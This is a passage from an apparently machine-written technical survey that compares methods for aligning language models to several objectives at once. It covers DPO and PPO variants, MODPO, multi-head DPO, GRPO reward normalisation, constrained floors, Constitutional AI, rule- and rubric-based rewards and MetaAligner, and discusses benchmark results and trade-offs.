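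The result changes with the middle-sized model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Badrinath and colleagues report 0.04 seconds per example on this model and 0.13 on the largest. Tripling the 0.04 for REBEL gives 0.12 seconds, so REBEL on the middle model takes about as long as DPO on the largest. In these two settings, REBEL won 70.2 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 68.4 per cent. That difference is within the noise, but the smaller model also needs only about 40 per cent as much compute per use.

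But REBEL also needs a reward model, and the comparison leaves out the time spent training it. Summaries are also short, so generation would take a larger share of the compute for a chatbot that writes long answers. The equal-compute argument therefore doesn't clearly favour either method, and a developer who already has to use a particular model size gets better results from on-policy training but needs more compute.

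### PPO and DPO on one objective

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO beat DPO in most of their tests. On HH with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. The gap was much larger on difficult programming problems, where an automatic test gives a nearly perfect reward. PPO raised the share that CodeLlama-34B solved from 15.2 to 22.4 per cent, while the model trained with DPO wrote meaningless code and solved none.

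The safety experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. It combined the two labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful response when both were safe and the safer one otherwise. An SFT model trained on general instructions gave safe answers 41.6 per cent of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4 per cent and PPO to 99.5 per cent.

DPO's result depended strongly on how closely the starting model matched the data. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, DPO reached 71.8 per cent. Removing the pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised this to 80.8 per cent. Much of DPO's disadvantage in a comparison can therefore come from training on responses the model would rarely write itself, and the remedy may be better data rather than a different algorithm.

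### How many rounds of new responses

Iterative DPO keeps DPO's loss but trains the model in rounds, each using new responses from the current model that a reward model has sorted into chosen and rejected. Starting from the model fine-tuned on safe responses, Xu and colleagues got a safety rate of 86.7 per cent after one round, 99.7 after two and 99.9 after four. This matched PPO on safety, but the answers were less helpful, scoring −2.96 for helpfulness to PPO's 1.69 on a scale where the dataset team's own model scores zero.

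Gao and colleagues used a similar procedure with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They trained with DPO on one round of this data and with REBEL on three rounds, generating new responses for each.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9 | 22.3 |
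| DPO | 44.9 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 30.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first round. Later rounds added less than two points on one benchmark and lost about four on the other, a drop that Gao and colleagues suspect was caused by overfitting to the prompts. They did not train with DPO on another model's responses for comparison, so the table doesn't show how much of the first-round gain depends on using the model's own responses.

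A single round is also the most efficient way to collect on-policy data. The model's weights stay fixed during generation, so the developer can generate all the responses in very large batches instead of stopping every 32 prompts to update them.

Label errors are another reason to stop early. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped in 10 per cent of the pairs. Performance peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They argue that each round inherits the previous round's mistakes because it uses the model from that round as its reference. Their method instead uses a weighted average of the models from all earlier rounds, and they report that this prevents the decline.

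The experiment is small, with one model and 12,000 training examples. The reward model that labelled the pairs also provided one of the two measures of success. The label errors in the experiment were random, whereas a toxicity classifier or a readability formula tends to make the same mistake on similar responses. Repeated rounds could reinforce that mistake more strongly than they would reinforce random errors.

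## Experiments with reward models: on-policy training against DPO variants

In Badrinath and colleagues' comparison, MODPO performed only slightly better than DPO, but the safety and reading-level scores hardly differed within most pairs. MODPO did much better in experiments where each objective had its own labels and a reward model trained on them. Those experiments show what a method can do with an informative signal. It is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if a developer without such labels used an off-the-shelf scorer instead.

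### MODPO against multi-objective reinforcement learning

In 2023 and 2024, Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards. Their safety experiment used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of provocative prompts with separate human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their experiment on long-form question answering used QA-Feedback, whose annotators chose the better answer and marked irrelevant passages, factual errors and missing information. All the models had 7 billion parameters.

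In the safety experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained models at six weightings with each method. They used two public reward models to relabel the pairs and later to score the results, so the test had a known correct answer. MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of reinforcement learning. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because training a model on its own samples quickly reinforces refusals, which are harmless. MODPO's lead grew with a stronger KL penalty, but its models had also moved a little further from the reference model. Zhou and colleagues then trained on the human labels and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the answers, and MODPO again had the better front.

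MODPO also outperformed on-policy reinforcement learning on long answers. Its lead was clearest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models score each part of a sentence +1 or −1. Zhou and colleagues suspect that these discrete rewards made the reinforcement learning gradient noisier. The lead was smaller for completeness, whose reward is continuous.

| Experiment | MODPO, GPU hours per model | Reinforcement learning, GPU hours per model |
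|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long answers | 9.4 | 34.0 |

At six weightings, the safety front costs about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with reinforcement learning.

The fronts probably overstate how well both methods perform. Zhou and colleagues tested each model every tenth of an epoch and kept only the results that lay on a front, so each front shows the best of many checkpoints. They also scored the long answers with the reward models used in training. Some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness had learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids errors and omissions but doesn't necessarily answer the question well.

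### Why MODPO did little on generic data

The data for the safety experiment suited MODPO in three ways that Badrinath and colleagues' data did not.

BeaverTails prompts invite harmful answers, so in many pairs one response is clearly safer than the other. In the mixture of HH, OpenAssistant and Reddit data, most pairs contain two harmless responses.

The reward models' scores were also on a suitable scale. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss makes differences between scores log-odds, the same scale as the hidden preference reward. If a model assigns an 88 per cent probability to one response being safer, the rewards differ by 2, and with equal weights the margin is 2. Badrinath and colleagues' margins were tiny unless they rescaled the scores.

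Finally, Zhou and colleagues started from the model that had generated the BeaverTails responses, so their training data was offline but close to the model's own output. By contrast, a model trained on Reddit comments has to generalise from text it would rarely generate.

A developer without human labels for the auxiliary objective can reproduce some of these conditions by scoring the SFT model's own answers to risky prompts, keeping the pairs with the largest difference in score, and rescaling the score until typical differences are about 1 or 2. This requires a scorer that ranks those pairs correctly.

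### PPO on an equal-weight sum

Shen and colleagues compared on-policy and offline training on three human values (helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness), using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and the UltraFeedback dataset. A language model had rated each response in the dataset on all three values. For each value, they paired the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one and dropped ties, which left between 50,800 and 59,200 pairs. They scored the results with reward models trained on such pairs.

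The on-policy method normalises the three reward signals, adds them with equal weights and trains with PPO. Multi-head DPO is the method proposed in the paper. DPO soup trains a separate DPO model for each objective and averages their parameters, while pooled DPO trains one ordinary DPO model on all the preference pairs. The last column is the sum of the three scores.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness | Sum |
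|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 1.07 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.604 | 0.306 | 0.201 | 1.11 |
| DPO soup | 0.613 | 0.322 | 0.215 | 1.15 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 1.20 |
| PPO on the summed reward | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 | 1.11 |
| Multi-head DPO | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 1.26 |

PPO achieved the highest helpfulness, but its truthfulness was 23 per cent lower than the base model's. Honesty fell by only 0.012, less than twice the variation between runs, although Shen and colleagues describe it as substantially reduced too.

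A summed reward allows this because PPO optimizes only the total. Suppose a confident, speculative answer scores 2 points above expectation for helpfulness, 0.5 below for honesty and 1 below for truthfulness. The equal-weight average is +0.17, so PPO makes every token of the answer more likely, including the false claims. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the total would be −0.2 and PPO would make the answer less likely. Other weights could change the result, but Shen and colleagues report PPO at only one setting, so their results give a single point rather than a Pareto front.

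PPO also did poorly on the equal-weight sum it was meant to maximise, so the choice of weights doesn't fully explain the result. PPO's total is below MODPO's and about the same as pooled DPO's. It would beat multi-head DPO only if a point of helpfulness counted nearly five times as much as a point of honesty or truthfulness.

Normalisation could have produced such an imbalance. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over the whole dataset equalises the overall spread, but training can use only the differences between responses to the same prompt. If the honesty reward varies mostly between prompts, while the helpfulness reward varies mostly between responses to the same prompt, helpfulness will dominate the updates even after normalisation. Shen and colleagues don't report the spread within prompts, so this remains a hypothesis. Poor PPO settings could also be the cause, since Xu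 and colleagues found that they mattered a lot on coding problems.

The trade-off is not inherent in the objectives. Across the evaluation set, helpfulness correlated with both honesty (0.72) and truthfulness (0.49). When Shen and colleagues used the helpfulness reward to guide the untrained base model during generation, it scored 0.671 for helpfulness, almost the same as PPO, but 0.405 for honesty and 0.279 for truthfulness. Choosing among ordinary sentences for helpfulness raised truthfulness, whereas PPO reached similar helpfulness with less truthful text. PPO may have moved to unusual answers for which the correlation no longer holds, which would explain the difference.

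A developer who trains on a summed reward from borrowed scorers therefore has to measure each objective separately afterwards.

### Separate output layers for each objective

Multi-head DPO gives each objective its own output layer, or head. The heads share the rest of the network and begin as slightly perturbed copies of the SFT model's output layer. Each preference pair passes through the head for its own objective, and training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary DPO losses. Conflicting labels from different objectives therefore update separate heads, although they still update the same shared layers.

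When the model generates text, the developer mixes the heads with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\, z_i\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of unnormalised token scores from head $i$. Mixing scores in this way amounts to taking a weighted geometric mean of the heads' probabilities, and there is a theoretical reason to want that. If head $i$ were the exact optimum for reward $r_i$, it would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r_i/\beta)$. The geometric mean of such models over whole responses is proportional to

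$$\prod_i \Big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}\Big)^{w_i} = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\Big)$$

which is the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. The developer could then choose the weights after training. Mixing token by token only approximates this, and real heads aren't exact optima.

In the human-values experiment, the heads hardly specialised. The helpfulness head scored 0.631 for helpfulness, and the other two scored 0.626. The truthfulness head scored 0.229 for truthfulness, slightly less than the honesty head. A mixture of the helpfulness and honesty heads scored 0.246 for truthfulness, more than the truthfulness head. The benefit therefore seems to come more from averaging several similar predictions than from control over the objectives. Individual heads were also close to MODPO on honesty and truthfulness, and most of the method's lead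 over MODPO appeared only after mixing the heads.

The advantage also varies by task. In mathematics, multi-head DPO matched pooled DPO on accuracy and raised the share of explanations that a judge model found engaging from 72 to 87 per cent. Separate heads brought no clear benefit in programming tutorials, where multi-head DPO scored 0.689 for accuracy and 0.451 for engagement, compared with 0.704 and 0.446 for pooled DPO. MODPO scored only 0.360 for engagement on the tutorials.

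Human annotators also found the multi-head model's mathematics explanations more engaging than the base model's, but by a smaller margin than the judge model did. On 100 problems, the judge rated 46 per cent of the base model's explanations and 85 per cent of the multi-head model's as engaging, a gain of 39 points. By majority vote, three human annotators rated 64 and 87 per cent as engaging, a gain of 23 points. On a larger set, GPT-4o's ratings showed a gain of only 12.6 points, partly because it already rated 84 per cent of the base model's explanations as engaging. Shen and colleagues say that GPT-4o's results closely match the original judge's in scale, but these figures don't support that.

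Multi-head DPO adds little computational overhead. With two heads, each response took 13 per cent longer to generate than with one, and memory use rose by 7 per cent. The method needs a preference label for every objective, but a scorer can supply these by ranking the responses to a prompt. Shen and colleagues pair the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one, which is worth copying because it avoids pairs that differ trivially.

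### Training only on conflicting pairs

Badrinath and colleagues expected MODPO to fail when labels contradict scores. Shen and colleagues' data allows a direct check, because helpfulness and honesty disagreed in 24.2 per cent of the samples. Shen and colleagues built a set of 7,500 pairs in which the more helpful response is always the less honest one. The base model and the SFT model have exactly the same scores as in the main experiment, so the conflicting pairs appear to have replaced the training data but not the test data.

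| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Pooled DPO | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| DPO soup | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| Multi-head DPO, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Multi-head DPO, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| Multi-head DPO, equal mixture | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooled DPO collapsed, but MODPO still improved on both objectives and lost less than 0.01 compared with training on the full data. MODPO can therefore learn even when objectives contradict each other, at least if both have informative ratings. This is further evidence that tiny margins caused MODPO's failure on Badrinath and colleagues' data.

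As intended, each head again had the best score on its own objective, and the mixture scored between them on both. Shen and colleagues give an example of the two objectives conflicting. For a question about what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head's response included speculation about the player's future, while the honesty head's response contained only information from the source passage.

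### Normalising several rewards in GRPO

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO that needs no value network. The model generates a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With several objectives, the simplest approach is to add each response's rewards and then normalise the total.

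Suppose the homework company scores helpfulness from 0 to 10 and readability as 0 or 1, and the model writes four answers to a question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Readability | Sum | Advantage, normalising the sum | Advantage, normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| D | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

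The sum ranks the answers in the same order as helpfulness alone, so readability has almost no effect on which answers training favours. Dividing the total by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it shrinks both parts equally. If the company instead normalises each reward within the group before adding them, the advantages for readability become +1 and −1, comparable to those for helpfulness. Training then reinforces answer C most, because it is both fairly helpful and easy to read.

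Normalising the sum can also remove information about how many objectives an answer meets. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail objectives and each group has two answers, one of which fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the other answer passes one objective, and 0 and 2 if it passes both, but the normalised advantages are −1 and +1 either way. Normalising each objective separately and then adding the results gives −1 and +1 in the first case and −2 and +2 in the second.

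Two extensions of GRPO, MO-GRPO and GDPO, apply this idea. MO-GRPO rescales each reward by its spread so that all rewards contribute comparably. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, then normalises the sum over the whole batch to keep the size of the updates stable.

Separate normalisation creates a different problem for rare harms. If four harmless answers have safety scores of 0.991, 0.990, 0.991 and 0.990, their normalised scores are +1, −1, +1 and −1, just as if two answers had been safe and two dangerous. Training would then optimise for classifier noise on every ordinary prompt. A developer using Badrinath and colleagues' safety scores with GRPO would therefore need to set a minimum standard deviation or apply the safety reward only to prompts where the answers' safety scores differ noticeably.

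GRPO needs scorers and prompts but no labelled pairs, so it suits a dataset with missing objectives. Normalisation makes the scores comparable in size, but a difference between two scores may still mean nothing.

### Floors instead of weights

A developer often knows the lowest acceptable level of safety but not what weight would achieve it. The constrained method that Agnihotri proposes, MOPO, therefore replaces the weights with a floor for each secondary objective. With a KL penalty, the problem is

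$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_k] \ge b_k \text{ for every secondary objective } k$$

By the standard theory of constrained optimisation, the solution has the same form as for a weighted sum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[r_1(x,y) + \textstyle\sum_k \lambda_k r_k(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

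The multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts as a weight, but the floor determines its value. It is zero when the model already meets the floor.

For example, suppose the reference model writes a helpful but unsafe answer half the time and a safe but unhelpful one the other half. The helpful answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, the safe one scores the reverse, and $\beta$ is 1. After training for helpfulness alone, the model gives the safe answer 27 per cent of the time. If the developer requires an average safety score of at least 0.8, the multiplier has to be 2.39. A different minimum or reference model would need a different multiplier, which the developer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

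A floor would also have excluded the PPO model in Shen and colleagues' experiment. If a developer had required honesty and truthfulness to be no worse than the base model's, then picked the most helpful trained model that qualified, they would have chosen multi-head DPO.

Agnihotri's method is iterative and has closed-form updates. The dissertation describes it as scalable to models with billions of parameters and robust to changes in its settings. Besides the toy problem with a known Pareto front, the dissertation compares empirical fronts on two language tasks, acting as a helpful assistant and summarizing Reddit posts, using the small model phi-1.5. It also traces a front by varying the harmlessness threshold.

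A floor on a model's average safety score works poorly when unsafe answers are rare. If fewer than 5 per cent of answers are unsafe, the average may already exceed 0.95, in which case a floor of 0.95 has no effect. The average can also be the same for twenty slightly imperfect answers as for nineteen perfect answers and one dangerous one. A developer can instead set the floor on the share of answers that pass a safety test, or measure it only on risky prompts, but both approaches still depend on how well the scorer judges safety.

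### Fresh responses and weights in the prompt

PPO and GRPO use the size of the combined reward. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, keep the model's own fresh responses but return to DPO's pairwise loss. They also train one model for all weightings, by stating the weights in the prompt. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw random weights that add up to 1, rounded to one decimal place, and put them in front of the prompt (for example, helpfulness 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2).
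2. Have the current model write two responses.
3. Score both with each reward model, without showing the reward models the weights.
4. Mark the response with the higher weighted sum as chosen and the other as rejected, and apply the DPO loss.

The same two responses can get opposite preference labels under different weights. If one scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.9, the first has the higher weighted score with the weights above (0.78 to 0.50), but the second does when the weights are reversed (0.80 to 0.42). The model can fit both labels only if its output depends on the weights.

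Gupta and colleagues tested this with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2. On HH, the rewards were helpfulness and harmlessness. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, one reward model estimated overall quality from human preferences, and another checked whether the summary followed from the post. They compared four other methods at similar compute:

- Rewarded soups, which train one model per objective with reinforcement learning and average the parameters.
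- Online DPO soups, which do the same with online DPO.
- Prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, which states the weights in the prompt as their own method does.
- Rewards-in-context, which puts target scores in the prompt and alternates between fine-tuning and selecting good samples.

Across 11 weightings of the objectives, the new method's Pareto front lay beyond every other front except that of online DPO soups. The soups scored higher on each single objective but gave worse trade-offs between those extremes, because a model trained only for helpfulness does badly on harmlessness, and averaging models doesn't fully fix that.

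The fronts are scored with the same reward models used in training, so Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses. They accepted a verdict only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the responses. A method won if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. Their method's win rates were between 3 and 15 per cent higher than those of the other methods. The lead was smallest over prompt-conditioned reinforcement learning, which used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Their method and the prompt-conditioned one specify the weights in the same way and train on fresh responses, so the result suggests that the choice between a DPO loss and reinforcement learning matters less than where the responses come from.

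That also qualifies Shen and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO. On-policy training doesn't necessarily sacrifice one objective for another, and testing a range of weights shows more than testing a single setting.

How often each weighting appears in training affects how well the model responds to it. Gupta and colleagues varied a parameter that makes training favour either extreme or nearly equal weights. On HH, training mostly on extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On TL;DR, after training mostly on nearly equal weights, the model wrote much the same summaries regardless of the weights in the prompt. The model responded only slightly to the weights after one pass through the prompts, and much more after further training.

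The summary experiment comes closest to the homework company's problem. The preference labels concern overall quality, while an existing model not trained on those labels scores factual consistency. The reward models can come from unrelated datasets, so no response needs both kinds of label. But Gemini judged the summaries only on quality and conciseness, so the evidence that they became more factual comes from the same scorer used in training. Gupta and colleagues note that this scorer gives concise summaries higher scores, so a model could raise its score partly by writing less.

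### Buying the most useful labels

A developer who has no trustworthy scorer can still collect labels, but the cost grows with the number of objectives. Vu and colleagues try to reduce this cost by deciding separately, for each response pair and objective, whether to buy a label. A pair may need a harmlessness label but not a helpfulness label.

In each round, the current model writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. With two objectives there are 6,000 possible labels, and the method buys 300, or 5 per cent. To choose them, it keeps a small estimator for each objective that predicts which response the label would favour. A label's value is

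$$u_k(z) = |q(z) - p_k(z)| \cdot \|\phi(z)\|_{V_k^{-1}}$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the first response in pair $z$ wins under the language model's implicit reward, and $p_k$ is the estimator's prediction for objective $k$. If $q$ is 0.8, the helpfulness estimator predicts 0.75 and the harmlessness estimator predicts 0.1, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.7. A helpfulness label would probably confirm the model's current preference, while a harmlessness label would probably correct it.

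The other factor measures novelty. The vector $\phi$ is the normalised direction in which training on the pair would move the model, and the matrix $V_k$ records the directions of pairs already selected for objective $k$. In one dimension, if $V_k$ starts at 1, the novelty factor is 1. After three selections in the same direction, each with a gap of 0.7, $V_k$ is $1 + 3 \times 0.49 = 2.47$ and the factor falls to 0.64. The method updates $V_k$ after every selection to avoid repeatedly choosing pairs that make the same correction.

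Training then uses DPO with RACO's method for combining the objectives' gradients. The initial round buys random labels, because the estimators know nothing yet. After six rounds every method has used 1,800 labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, the results were:

| Model | Average reward, random | Average reward, selective | Worst objective, random | Worst objective, selective | Win rate, random | Win rate, selective |
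|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 10.72 | 5.43 | 6.74 | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 8.71 | 3.79 | 7.66 | 66.5% | 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.66 | 8.54 | 9.13 | 58.7% | 59.3% |

Selection helped most on the weaker objective, especially for Llama. On the datasets with four and five objectives, it beat random choice by at most 0.65 points in average reward, on scores between about 68 and 80. ActiveDPO, an earlier method that selects whole pairs, did worse than random choice for all three models on PKU-SafeRLHF. Random choice is therefore a strong baseline, and a selection rule that ignores objectives can waste the labeling budget.

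Reward models supplied the labels, so the experiment measures how efficiently the method uses labels, not how well it copes with human annotators. The results suggest that a developer with no labels should buy a few hundred judgements on fresh responses before paying to label an entire dataset.

Rare harms remain difficult at this scale. With two objectives, the random round provides 150 labels for each. If 5 per cent of responses are unsafe, only about 15 of the 150 harmlessness labels concern a pair with an unsafe response, and the estimator has to use those 15 to learn which pairs to label next. A developer could give the estimator a better start by choosing risky prompts for the random round.

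## Experiments in which a written description replaces the labels

The homework company could also replace both the readability formula and the paid labels with one written sentence, such as "a ten-year-old should be able to understand the answer", and have a language model apply it. The model can use the sentence to choose between two answers, rewrite an answer, or influence each word as another model writes it.

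### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known early example. They wanted a model that was both helpful and harmless, but they collected human preference labels only for helpfulness. For harmlessness they wrote 16 short principles, most of which are variations on the question of which response is less harmful or unethical.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. In each of up to four rounds, it then criticised its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrote the answer. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

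In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model received both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for the two options, rescaled to sum to 1, became the label. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for option A and 0.2 for option B gave a label of 75 per cent for A. When the model reasoned in writing first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so Bai and colleagues limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent. They combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning.

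This method has no explicit weight for harmlessness. Each comparison concerns only one objective, and the two objectives mostly have separate prompts, so no single label requires trading one off against the other. The balance between them depends on the mixture of data and on how the reward model generalises.

Crowdworkers compared models with 52 billion parameters. They judged the model trained with a written description to be more harmless than one trained on human labels for both objectives, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive. Part of the gain may come from a change in instructions, since these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasion.

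*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared model-made and human labels more directly by using each in the same training procedure. Human raters found 88 per cent of answers harmless after training on model-made labels, 76 per cent after training on human labels, and 64 per cent after supervised fine-tuning alone. The two kinds of label did about equally well on helpfulness and summaries.

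### Rules and rubrics as rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves much open to interpretation by the model that applies it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI split their safety policy into narrower propositions, each true or false of a response, such as that it apologises, that it judges the user, or that it contains disallowed content. Rules then specify which combinations are best for each type of request. For example, a refusal of a dangerous request should include a brief apology and no lecture.

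A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the reward is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human helpfulness preferences. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights $w_i$ to synthetic responses that the rules had ranked, then trained with PPO. They measured how often a model avoided unsafe answers and how often it avoided refusing harmless requests, and combined the two rates into an F1 score. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, and a baseline trained on human safety labels scored 91.7.

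The largest grader agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 90 per cent of the time, and the smallest less than half the time. The same written rules can therefore produce a good reward or a useless one, depending on which model applies them.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate list of criteria for each prompt, whereas Mu and colleagues wrote one set of rules for a whole policy. A strong language model writes each list with the help of a reference answer and marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge model checks the response against the list, and the result is the reward for GRPO training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, this improved scores by up to a relative 30 per cent or so over training on a judge's single overall rating of each response. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so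 the test closely resembles the training signal.

Rubrics can also be used with a preference loss. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues extracted a checklist from each user's instruction, scored pairs of responses against it, and trained on the pairs with DPO. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved on all five benchmarks, with a 3-point gain on Arena-Hard. For the homework company, a checklist would split a vague request for easy text into several smaller questions, but a model would still answer most of them.

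### MetaAligner: correcting another model's answers

The methods so far use the description during training, so each new objective requires another training run. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a separate model to rewrite finished answers, with the objectives named in that model's prompt.

They build the training data from pairs of responses that come with a preference for each objective. For each pair, they sort the objectives by whether the first response is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. In one example from HH, a user asks which Asian country the assistant likes. In the first response, the assistant picks Kolkata, or perhaps Xi'an because it is "just a cool place to visit". In the second, it picks Thailand and Japan for their culture and history.

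| Objective | Score of the first response | Score of the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Harmless | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Humorous | 0.43 | 0.29 |

This pair produces two training examples. In one, the prompt contains the first response and asks for an edit that improves harmlessness and helpfulness, and the target is the second response. In the other, the prompt contains the second response and asks for more humour, and the target is the first. Every objective comes with a one-sentence description, and the order of the objectives is random. The loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the target:

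$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \delta(y \mid x, y_0, O)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the correcting model, $y_0$ the response to improve, $O$ the list of descriptions and $y$ the better response.

In the example, the correcting model also learns from the differences in harmlessness and humor as if they were real, even though the harmlessness scores differ by only 0.02 and neither answer contains a joke. Treating two scores as equal when they differ by less than a set minimum would remove such cases.

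In training, the model first learns to copy responses unchanged, then to turn a response into one that is equally good on the named objectives, and finally to improve a response. Leaving out the middle step lowered the average win rate by 3.5 points on both HH and UltraFeedback. Leaving out the copying step lowered it by less than a point.

The labels still need a source. Yang and colleagues used public reward models for HH and GPT-4's ratings for UltraFeedback. Only a third, smaller dataset, on the analysis of mental health posts, had human labels. Psychology doctoral students rated four answers to each of its 1,200 queries for correctness, informativeness and professionalism.

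### What MetaAligner gained over other methods

GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the dataset's own response, one objective at a time. The table gives the average win rate of Llama-2-Chat-7B's answers. The values in the first row are the final win rates minus the reported gains.

| Method | GPU hours | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 56.6 | 15.9 |
| Multi-objective RLHF | 1,892 | 63.8 | 31.4 |
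| "MODPO" | 406 | 69.0 | 34.1 |
| SFT with target scores in the prompt | 247 | 72.7 | 31.5 |
| MetaAligner, 1.1 billion parameters | 120 | 71.5 | 28.3 |
| MetaAligner, 7 billion parameters | 243 | 80.8 | 49.8 |

For the row labelled "MODPO", Yang and colleagues gave each response a combined score, marked the higher-scoring one as chosen and applied the plain DPO loss with no margin, so the row does not test Zhou and colleagues' method. Reinforcement learning with equal weights lowered helpfulness on HH from 55.0 to 51.2 per cent and raised humour from 62.3 to 77.5. Shen and colleagues' PPO model had similarly improved on one objective while getting worse on another.

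The training hours also exclude the computation needed to run the corrector. MetaAligner rewrites every answer, so a 7-billion-parameter corrector roughly doubles the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. The proportional increase is much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model, and a developer can use the same corrector with models whose weights are not available, such as GPT-3.5. However, a corrector much weaker than the main model can reduce the quality of its answers. The smallest MetaAligner made Claude 3 Sonnet's answers 3.8 points worse on harmlessness.

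A large model may not need a trained corrector. Yang and colleagues also used MetaAligner's prompts to ask Llama-2-Chat-70B to improve its own answers. On UltraFeedback, this raised its average win rate from about 37 to 58 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter MetaAligner raised it to 64. The written descriptions and a capable model were therefore enough for about three-quarters of the gain. On HH, self-revision raised the win rate from 68 to 74 per cent, about a third of the gain from MetaAligner, which raised it to 88. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models follow editing instructions much better, so the advantage of a trained corrector may have shrunk.

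### Objectives withheld from training

The UltraFeedback version of MetaAligner trained on instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Yang and colleagues then added six objectives that it had never trained on, each with a short description:

- Specific: refers to facts and details instead of vague arguments.
- Factual: is correct and contains no invented statements.
- Readable: is easy to understand and "not too technical for laymen".
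- Fair: considers different points of view.
- Repeat: doesn't make the same point again and again.
- Length: is concise.

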